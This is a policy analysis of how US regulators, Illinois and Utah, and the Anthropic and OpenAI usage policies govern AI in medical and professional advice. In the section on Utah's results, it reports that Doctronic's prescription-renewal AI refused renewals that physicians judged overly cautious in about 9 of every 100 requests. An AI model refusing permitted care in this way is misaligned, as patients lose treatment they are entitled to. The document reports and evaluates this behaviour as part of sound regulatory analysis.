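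The FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate, as an article in the National Law Review points out. Continuing a blood thinner may be the only sensible choice for a simple extraction. But when the bleeding risk is higher, the Scottish and American guidance can differ, and a developer might struggle to show that either recommendation was the only appropriate one.

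The FDA used to treat the urgency of a decision mainly as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. It now treats urgency mainly as a reason to fail the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. The outcome is usually the same. Software that warns a clinician of a possible stroke or sepsis is still a device, and the concession on single recommendations does not cover it.

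The FDA now also considers automation bias under the fourth criterion. When it judges whether a clinician can review a recommendation independently, it takes into account how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It recognises that clinicians may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Independent review helps more with wrong advice than with missing advice, because a clinician cannot check a recommendation the tool never made, such as one about a patient's heart valve.

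### Wellness products for consumers

Congress also excluded software for healthy living from the definition of a device, if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA goes further and does not enforce its device rules for low-risk products that link healthy habits to a chronic disease, if the link is well established. *Refresh on General Wellness* (Roberts and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of an app that tracks calories and claims that a balanced diet may help people live well with type 2 diabetes.

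The FDA revised its wellness guidance on the same day as its decision support guidance, mainly to deal with wearable sensors. A wristband that displays blood pressure can count as a wellness product if the values are accurate and the maker does not suggest a medical use. It may also notify the user that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but the message must not name a disease, describe the reading as abnormal or recommend treatment. These limits stop an unreviewed product from diagnosing people, but a user may be told to see a professional without learning why or how soon.

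According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), the revised guidance does not specifically address AI products, and questions remain about wellness chatbots. The rules for wearables suggest where the limits might be. Encouraging people to walk more is wellness advice, but telling a patient to skip a blood thinner is treatment advice, whatever the company calls the product, and a chatbot can easily do both in one conversation.

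### Chatbots with no stated medical purpose

A general-purpose assistant can answer a patient's medical question even if its provider never gave it a medical purpose. The FDA has not settled whether answering such questions makes the assistant a medical device.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI products that companies intend for diagnosing or treating psychiatric conditions. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee therefore left aside assistants such as ChatGPT.

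According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI*, experts wanted the FDA to distinguish, among the products discussed, devices sold directly to consumers from prescription devices with clinical oversight. They also wanted a clearer line between devices and wellness products. If the FDA followed this advice, a clinician's involvement would affect how the FDA treats devices as well as which software is exempt.

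In January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, suggested that the agency would not regulate general chatbots. In an interview covered by Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he said that companies can offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation unless they claim that it is medical grade. He gave ChatGPT and Google as examples of such software, according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*, and said that the FDA would still guard against major safety concerns.

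These were remarks on television, not formal policy, and they are hard to reconcile with the guidance the FDA published that month, which treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. The two are consistent only if a chatbot's answers are information and not recommendations. That may be true when an assistant explains what a drug does, but not when it tells someone to skip tomorrow's dose.

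Some legal critics think a health chatbot can already be a medical device. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue this about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 with a statement that it was not for diagnosis or treatment. They point out that the FDA can look beyond a company's statements to the product's design and to what the company knows about its use. In their view, if OpenAI does not stop people from seeking diagnoses, that is a design choice and therefore evidence of what the product is for.

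The lack of a safeguard against questions about symptoms is weak evidence by itself, because search engines don't block such questions either. The argument is stronger for a product that tailors its answers to users' medical records, because a company that builds such a feature should expect users to ask what their own symptoms mean.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a possible approach to generative AI in medical devices, set out in its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA's page for the paper stresses that it is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also leaves open which AI functions are devices. The paper therefore does not settle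 the status of general-purpose chatbots, but it suggests how the FDA might rank patient-facing tools that do count as devices.

The FDA's proposed grid resembles IMDRF's. One axis is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: non-directive information, information that directs action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output.

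Information alone can rank high on this grid. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, describes some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department, or telling a patient how to adjust their insulin, is high-risk. This differs sharply from Makary's view that software can avoid regulation if it only provides information.

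Software for patients may also rank higher on the consequences axis because patients cannot check the output. IMDRF's note has a similar effect, since it treats a serious condition as critical when the user is a patient.

The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an answer can direct action without words such as "should" if it is specific and personal enough, and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. For example, it is fairly general to tell a patient that people on apixaban sometimes skip a dose before a major dental procedure, but an assistant that tells her to skip tomorrow's tablet because her extraction is at nine is directing her to act, even if it also suggests calling the dentist.

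The whole conversation matters for the same reason. The patient may begin by asking what apixaban does, mention the extraction later and end up receiving an instruction about her dose. Innolitics reports that the FDA would assess how conversations are likely to develop in practice, and would test the finished product rather than the model alone. In those tests, refusing too often would count as a failure, as would sending too many or too few people to emergency care.

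Covington warns that formal rules may take months or years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance came years later. There are few precedents in the meantime. MedTech Dive reported after the August paper that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, points to an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model for the conversation with a fixed protocol underneath, and a clinician supervises it.

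### Objections to both rules

Some critics think the exemption relies too much on clinicians. Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post, argues that the January guidance leaves more sophisticated software without FDA oversight, although the quality of explanations varies and automation bias is a problem. The FDA accepts that a clinician cannot review a recommendation properly in an emergency, but a dentist with a full waiting room may also be rushed, even if the patient's decision is not urgent.

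Provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an obvious interest in avoiding liability. Still, a dentist can only check a recommendation for the patient in the chair, and cannot know how often the tool is wrong across thousands of patients. This is a greater problem with exempt tools, because the FDA does not evaluate them either.

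Other critics worry that strict rules will keep useful tools from patients. Stinson (2026), in *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*, welcomes the agency's restraint and sees major implications for cost, access and people's control over their own care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports a two-axis grid but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access to beneficial tools. These concerns are reasonable, because a patient who cannot reach her dentist the evening before an extraction may have to guess if no assistant can answer her question.

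The current rules may also discourage the wrong products. A company that builds an app for patients on blood thinners, tests it against dental guidance and advertises it for that use has made a medical device, and may need the FDA's clearance. A company whose general-purpose assistant answers the same question can say the assistant is not for medical use, and so far the FDA has left such products alone. If the cost of clearance stops the first company, patients will probably ask the general assistant, which may have had far less testing on blood thinners.

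The FDA could correct this by treating general-purpose assistants as devices, but it would then have to decide what evidence to require for a product that can answer almost any medical question. Congress could instead extend the exemption to tools for patients that explain their recommendations. That would help companies offer specialised tools, but it would leave patients to check advice that many of them could not judge.

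## Two US states: Illinois requires a therapist, Utah phases out the doctor's review

US states license doctors and therapists, so a state can regulate AI by deciding which parts of their work still need a licensed person. Illinois has reserved therapy for licensed people since August 2025, regardless of how well an AI system performs. Utah allows a few companies to prescribe medicines with AI. Doctors check every prescription at first, then only a sample if the results are good. A product in Utah can therefore start as a professionally reviewed tool and later treat most patients without a doctor's check, even if the model has not changed.

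### What Illinois allows a therapist to do

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* into law on 4 August 2025. Its stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), the law is also meant to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. Protecting jobs is a reason to keep the restrictions even if AI therapy turns out to be safe, but it doesn't weaken the safety argument.

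Licensed therapists may use AI for two kinds of support. Administrative support covers appointments, billing and general messages that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support is closer to the therapy itself and includes preparing therapy notes, tracking progress in anonymised data, and finding outside services for a client. The therapist remains fully responsible for whatever the AI produces.

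Clients must consent if the therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support, such as turning the recording into notes. The therapist must explain in writing that AI will process the session and for what purpose. The client must agree explicitly and in writing, and can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The Act does not require this consent for billing software, or for notes that a therapist dictates after an unrecorded session.

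A therapist may not allow AI to do any of the following:

1. Make independent therapeutic decisions.
2. Interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication.
3. Generate recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval.
4. Detect emotions or mental states.

Human review changes what is allowed only for treatment plans and recommendations. A therapist can have AI draft a plan for a client with panic attacks and then correct it. But she cannot have AI judge from the client's voice whether he is depressed, even if she treats the result only as a hint. The ban on direct interaction is also broad, because therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. A clinic's booking chatbot might break the rule by replying kindly to a client who writes that he can't cope.

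The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and circumstances. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. The penalties could stop a large company if each conversation is a violation, but would hardly matter to it if a whole product counts as one.

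### What the Illinois law leaves out

The four prohibitions apply to licensed therapists. A single rule bars everyone else from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The rule explicitly covers therapy offered through internet-based AI, so a company cannot sell an AI therapist in Illinois, even with a clear warning that it is not human.

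The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. An AI product could hardly qualify for the first two, since the Act defines them as provided by religious leaders and by people with lived experience, respectively. Self-help is the obvious exemption for a company to claim. It clearly covers a workbook on anxiety, but a chatbot that asks what the user is anxious about and adapts its advice to the answers may not count as "materials".

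The Act has no specific exemption for general-purpose assistants. They fall outside it only if they do not provide therapy, which it defines as services provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. A broad reading of "improve" could cover any comforting conversation, but "provided to" suggests that the provider's purpose matters. The provider of a general-purpose assistant can argue that it offers help with any task.

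The law is strictest where a professional is most likely to notice that something has gone wrong. If a company sells a chatbot that treats burnout to the employee who wonders whether to leave her job, it is probably offering therapy illegally. If she tells a general-purpose assistant that work is making her miserable, she may get much the same conversation, but the company behind the assistant has a good argument that the Act doesn't apply. Her own therapist is not allowed to give her a chatbot to talk to between sessions, even one that the therapist has tested and monitors.

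Nevada passed a comparable restriction on AI in mental health in June 2025, two months before Illinois did. Utah chose a lighter rule the same year, which lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they meet certain requirements. The law, H.B. 452, limits how the chatbots use people's personal information and requires companies to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

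### Access and free speech

The Illinois rule is hardest on people who can't get a therapist. In Utah, which has the same problem, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that most counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, leaving up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care. Without an AI therapist, someone on a long waiting list may have no therapist at all.

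Supporters of the law can reply that a bad substitute for a therapist may be worse than none, particularly for someone who is suicidal, and that people can still use self-help products. They can also argue that therapists may have time for more clients if AI writes notes and handles billing. These replies are reasonable, but the law may push people from specialised products towards less tested general-purpose assistants, as US device rules may do (see section 3).

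The law also raises a free speech question, because a therapy chatbot produces only words. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection, but accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally restricts speech. Illinois can argue that it regulates the offer of a health service, as states have long done with human therapists, and leaves companies free to publish what they like about depression. That argument seems fairly strong for a product sold as therapy, but it would be much weaker if the state applied the law to a general-purpose assistant that had consoled someone after a bad day.

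### How Utah lets AI prescribe

US law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Utah still has that requirement, but its legislature created an AI office in 2024 that can grant companies some relief from state rules. The office and the agency that regulates the profession can together sign a "regulatory mitigation" agreement with a company. The agreement relaxes particular state rules for one product for up to 12 months, and the office can extend it. Federal rules on medical devices still apply.

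Every prescription goes out under the licence of a physician who works with the company Doctronic, even after physicians stop reviewing the prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits the state not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI authorised. Naming a physician gives pharmacists and patients someone to contact, but it is not human review if the physician never looks at the case.

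Patients keep their right to sue. Companies must carry insurance for harm from the AI or be able to cover the cost themselves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla Health, which treats acne, from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. These rules give companies a reason to be careful at every stage, but nobody can sue until someone has traced an injury to the prescription.

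### Renewing prescriptions

Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Its AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list had about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excluded controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs. The state later removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

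The patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Doctronic compares the photograph with a national database of prescriptions. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

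The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so the AI can decide whether to renew a patient's prescription for either drug. It is not allowed to tell her to skip a dose before a tooth extraction, because that would change her treatment. The agreement does not cover Doctronic's free chatbot, which answers health questions. If she asks the chatbot about the extraction, none of the pilot's stages of physician review apply to its answer.

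Legion Health has a narrower agreement that covers psychiatric drugs a patient already takes, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. Legion's AI must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. A third company, August AI, has a renewal pilot.

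### The first results

In the early months of the Doctronic pilot, physicians reviewed every case before the pharmacy received it. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

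In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician did not approve a renewal and asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

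The 97% figure favors the AI because only renewals that the first physician had questioned got a second opinion, so the second round could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have sent some approved renewals to a second physician. Legion has to reach more than 98% agreement in its first stage, and Nolla has to reach 95%. Doctronic would miss both standards at 91% but meet Nolla's at 97%.

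The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals, or about 9 in every 100 requests, overly cautious. Such refusals are usually safer than wrong approvals, but a patient who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting for a physician could have a stroke. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more requests. If it does, the earlier results will no longer describe the system patients use.

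The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they could confirm its reasoning but might not know what it had failed to ask.

Another objection about missing information, raised in Drug Topics (2026), is that the AI cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing a blood pressure drug, though a pharmacist can. Doctronic replies that clinicians often renew such prescriptions without seeing the patient either. The comparison is fair for many renewals, but it judges the AI against current practice, which may itself be poor. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record.

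In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter, which 11 of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare reports that the board learned of the agreement only after the system was live and wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state kept the pilot going but set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, viewed the pilot more favourably and said it had meaningful safeguards (Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*).

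The state later tightened the rule for leaving the first stage. Doctronic originally needed 250 patients in total, which is fewer than two for each drug on the list. Now each group of medications needs 250 prescriptions and the state's approval, so a good record with allergy tablets no longer helps reduce the review of blood thinners.

### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI diagnoses the condition and starts the treatment. The pilot is limited to adults with mild to moderate acne, who can receive topical drugs from an approved list. Anyone who needs another kind of drug goes to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

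Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. They then check in weekly and can message a physician at any time.

*Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Leib, 2026) describes three stages of review at Nolla, based on the company's announcement. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, of up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

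| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of nearly 200 common drugs | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | New prescriptions for acne drugs applied to the skin |
| Physicians approve each case first | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
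| Later review | 5–10% each month | A random sample each month | 10% each month, plus side effects and escalations |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

### What a run of error-free cases shows

Suppose physicians review Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If each prescription independently has a probability p of containing an error, the chance of seeing no errors in n prescriptions is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 is about 5%, and at higher error rates it is even lower.

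Statisticians therefore call 3% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For n cases, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. It is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% |
| 250 (Legion's first stage, or one Doctronic medication group) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% |
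| 1,250 (Legion's first two stages) | 0.24% |

KSL describes Nolla's second stage as the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600 and lower the bound to 0.5%.

How reassuring these bounds are depends on the harm an error could do. An error rate of just under 3% may be tolerable for acne creams if most errors mean irritated skin or a few wasted weeks. For blood thinners, even 1.2% could mean that 12 in every thousand patients get a wrong decision about a drug that prevents strokes.

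Nolla can also advance if physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, since that still meets the 95% target, but the upper bound on the disagreement rate is then about 10%. Many disagreements will be about equally good creams, so a 10% disagreement rate does not mean a 10% rate of harm. But the target counts those disagreements the same as dangerous ones, so the separate condition on serious adverse events matters.

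That condition can easily miss rare harms. If one prescription in 2,000 caused a serious reaction, the chance of seeing none in 500 cases would be 78%, so Nolla would probably pass. If 100,000 people then used the app, about 50 would have the reaction. The company would need about 30,000 cases without a serious reaction to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000. The condition could also miss harms that take months to appear, because the first two stages need to last only four and eight weeks.

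The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, 100 apparently clean cases are compatible with an error rate of about 6%. Nolla's use of two independent physicians should help in the first stage, but both see the same photographs and questionnaire, so neither can see a fact missing from them. Experiments can measure how often professionals miss a machine's mistakes (see section 6).

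The bound also applies only if later patients resemble the earlier ones. If only 10 of the first 500 patients have some unusual skin condition, the upper bound for that group after a clean record is about 26%, not 0.6%. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to offer the service to people aged 13 and over, but results from adults would not show whether it is safe for minors. A new version of the model raises the same problem because its errors may differ from those of the version the physicians checked.

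Once physicians check only a 10% sample, errors become harder to find. If the AI issues five bad prescriptions in a month, there is a 59% chance that none of them is in the sample. Reviewing every reported side effect helps a good deal with harms that patients notice, but a patient whose acne cream doesn't work may cancel the subscription instead of reporting the problem.

### A fixed requirement or one that relaxes

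An advantage of Utah's approach is that the state learns from it. The results are limited, but they already show that Doctronic's AI refuses too often and that the original 250-patient threshold was too low for such a long list of drugs. Illinois will learn little about AI therapy because its rule keeps it off the market. If the technology improves, the legislature will have to rely on evidence from elsewhere to decide whether to change the law.

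The Illinois rule protects people from mistakes that nobody has thought to measure. Utah's rule depends on choosing the right measures and a high enough threshold, and the company saves money on physicians' time by moving quickly to less review. Utah can end an agreement at any time, but a decision to restore full review would have to be based largely on a small monthly sample and patient reports.

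The rules differ partly because the tasks differ. Physicians can look at a photograph and mostly agree on whether a patient has mild acne. Therapists may disagree about whether to comfort a client or challenge him, and the result may not be clear for months. Counting how often therapists agreed with the AI would therefore be a weaker test of safety. Similarly, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer could do more harm or would be harder to undo. It has excluded emergency care and patients whose condition is unstable from its pilots.

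This supports caution about AI therapy, but not a permanent ban. Researchers can measure symptoms of depression before and after treatment, and compare a chatbot with a waiting list or a human therapist. The current law makes no exception for products with excellent trial results. Illinois could allow supervised trials and relax the requirement for products that do well.

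## What Anthropic and OpenAI require of those who build on their models

AI companies set their own risk tiers through usage policies, which customers must accept to use a model. A company that builds a health app on Claude or on one of OpenAI's models has to follow the model maker's policy as well as the law. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely mainly on human review to control the riskier uses. They can change their rules much faster than a legislature can. Each announced a new version of its policy in October 2026 that took effect in November.

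### What Anthropic counts as high-risk

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic bans some uses, such as suggesting whom the police should arrest, even if a human reviews the output. It allows other uses on extra conditions, which apply mainly to a "High-risk AI Recommendation", meaning a recommendation in one of eleven areas. Anthropic has separate safety rules for machines that Claude controls, such as a device that adjusts a patient's drug dose.

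| Area | What counts as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising a person on their rights or on what to do in a specific legal matter; preparing documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosing; starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment, including a dose; interpreting a person's symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Recommending specific investments to a person; advising them on their own taxes or preparing their return |
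| Credit | Approving, refusing or setting the terms of a loan; scoring creditworthiness |
| Insurance | Pricing or cancelling a policy; deciding a claim or what the policy covers |
| Housing | Ranking, approving or refusing applications to rent or buy; ending a tenancy; starting an eviction |
| Employment | Screening, hiring, promoting, evaluating or dismissing people; setting their pay or hours |
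| Education and credentials | Deciding admissions, professional licences or misconduct cases; grading exams that determine them |
| Healthcare access | Setting priority on a waiting list; deciding who is eligible for a treatment or programme |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding whether someone gets a benefit, and how much |
| Legal status and adjudication | Deciding a civil or administrative case, or someone's immigration status |

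The first three areas are mostly about advice to a person, and the other eight are about decisions that institutions make. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes many institutional decisions but hardly any of the consumer advice that Anthropic covers. Anthropic's list still has gaps. An app that tells someone which credit card debt to pay off first gives personal financial advice, but it probably falls outside the finance area, and the credit area covers only the lender's side.

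Anthropic permits the institutional uses, such as ranking job applicants, if a person reviews them. Even if its policy excluded these uses, the European Commission would not accept an exclusion that appeared only in the terms of service (see section 2).

### Review and disclosure

A company that uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation has two duties. The first is to have a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation "meaningfully review" it before the advice reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone carries out the decision. A reviewer is qualified if she has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. She remains responsible for whether the advice or decision is accurate and appropriate.

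Second, the company must clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or who is the subject of the decision, that AI helped to produce it. The company does not have to name Claude or Anthropic.

These two duties are nearly all the tier requires. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must also test it, document it and manage its risks, whereas Anthropic requires none of that when Claude makes recommendations. The tier's protection depends almost entirely on the reviewer. The policy does not explain what makes a review meaningful, so it is unclear whether a lawyer who approves 200 letters a day complies.

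Anthropic, however, requires someone to review each recommendation in advance. If a company in Utah built its prescribing system on Claude, it would break this policy in the later stages of a pilot, when physicians check only a sample of prescriptions afterwards, even though the state permits this. The policy applies alongside local law, so a state cannot relax it.

### The line between information and tailored advice

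Anthropic excludes several kinds of work that are related to high-risk recommendations but do not provide one:

- general information, such as what a law says or how a treatment works
- wellness content, such as education about sleep or exercise
- help with understanding advice or a decision that a qualified person has already given
- internal drafting, research and summaries that are not the final recommendation
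- carrying out a decision that a person has already made, or applying a fixed rule that leaves the model no judgment about the individual
- business operations that do not involve advice or decisions about a specific person.

Information becomes advice when the assistant applies it to someone's circumstances. The FDA suggested a similar distinction in its August discussion paper (see section 3).

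Distinguishing general from tailored advice is sensible, but it may make some advice less safe. A company can save the cost of a reviewer by keeping its answers general, so its app might explain the usual rule on apixaban without asking whether the patient has a metal heart valve. A patient with such a valve could then apply the rule to herself. Asking about her heart would probably make the advice safer, but the advice would then be tailored and the company would need a reviewer.

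The exclusion for explanations helps people who have already seen a professional. If a dentist has told a patient to delay her morning tablet, an app can explain why. But if she then says the dentist now plans to remove three teeth instead of one, and asks whether the instruction still holds, the answer would be a new recommendation.

The exclusion for drafting and research matters most for professionally reviewed tools. A dentist who asks Claude to summarise the guidance on apixaban, and then reaches her own view, is doing research and need not tell the patient. If she asks whether this patient should skip a dose and passes on the reply, she is delivering a high-risk recommendation and has to tell the patient that AI was involved. She may find it hard to tell which she has done, because a good summary for the right drug and procedure nearly contains the recommendation.

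### Decisions wholly in the person's favour

Where the law permits, an insurer may use Claude to approve a claim and pay it in full without anyone checking first. Companies and agencies can also skip the review when they approve coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, accept someone into a healthcare programme, or grant or continue a public benefit. Someone must still review any refusal, reduced payment or approval with conditions.

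Anthropic gives no reason for this exception, but it says the high-risk requirements are meant to protect individuals. A claimant who gets everything she asked for has nothing to appeal, and a mistaken payment mostly costs the insurer. A review would delay her money without protecting her, and would take up time that the insurer's staff could spend reviewing refusals.

The exception does not cover approvals that could easily hurt the person who receives them. A borrower may be unable to repay a loan, so a person has to review the approval. Public benefits are a harder case, because an agency that overpays someone by mistake may later demand the money back. When a healthcare programme has limited places, accepting one patient may make another wait, but Anthropic's exception depends only on the effect on the person whose case is being decided.

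### How Anthropic's rules developed

Anthropic has required professional review of some consumer advice since at least September 2023. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) applied the requirement to businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. It also banned automated decisions about whether people could get credit, jobs or housing.

In June 2024 the company replaced that ban with a requirement for review and created a high-risk tier. According to Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), it did so because organisations were using its products to help make decisions that needed specialised expertise and could have significant consequences for individuals. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed seven areas in the tier: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published media content. A professional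 had to review advice for consumers or the public, and decisions about an individual. Anthropic encouraged but did not require review of other output.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) described the requirements as applying only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. Anthropic wanted to clarify this because more businesses were using Claude. But if a bank's staff see Claude's recommendation to refuse a loan and the applicant sees only the bank's letter, it is not obvious whether the output is consumer-facing. The November 2026 version avoids this problem by covering any high-risk recommendation that someone uses to carry out a decision, whoever reads it.

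Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the latest changes as clarifications. Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) likewise reports that Anthropic says the duties are unchanged and the list of areas is more precise.

The duties are similar, but the list now covers different uses. The 2024 version included anything related to "financial decisions", which would cover advice on paying off debt. The current version names particular acts, and debt advice is not one of them. Automatically generated news and other published content is also no longer on the high-risk list, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. A company that publishes such content no longer needs a reviewer under these rules, unless the content falls into one of the eleven areas.

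### OpenAI's two rules

OpenAI's policy is shorter and leaves more to interpretation. *Usage policies* (2025), effective from 29 October 2025, barred people from using OpenAI's services to give "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Its examples were legal and medical advice.

Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health and legal questions, and the betting platform Kalshi said so in a post it later deleted. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, replied that the rule was not new, according to techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*. The earlier policy already barred users from giving others tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review.

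OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, bans "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice of the kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also bars customers from suggesting that the AI itself has professional credentials. OpenAI's changelog mentions clearer requirements for high-stakes uses but does not explain the new wording on advice.

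OpenAI's advice rule depends on two vague terms. The first is advice that "requires a license", which can vary by state because US states define the practice of law differently. Anthropic avoids this problem by listing the acts it considers high-risk, so an app that gives legal advice on Claude needs a qualified reviewer even where anyone may give such advice. The second is "appropriate involvement". OpenAI does not specify whether a lawyer must approve every answer, as a cautious company would require, or whether it is enough for a lawyer to write the questions and review a sample of conversations each month.

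A separate rule bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as housing, employment, credit, insurance, law and medicine. In 2025 the rule covered only "decisions", but the new version adds transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to services. The broader wording fits AI agents, which can file a form or move money as well as recommend doing so.

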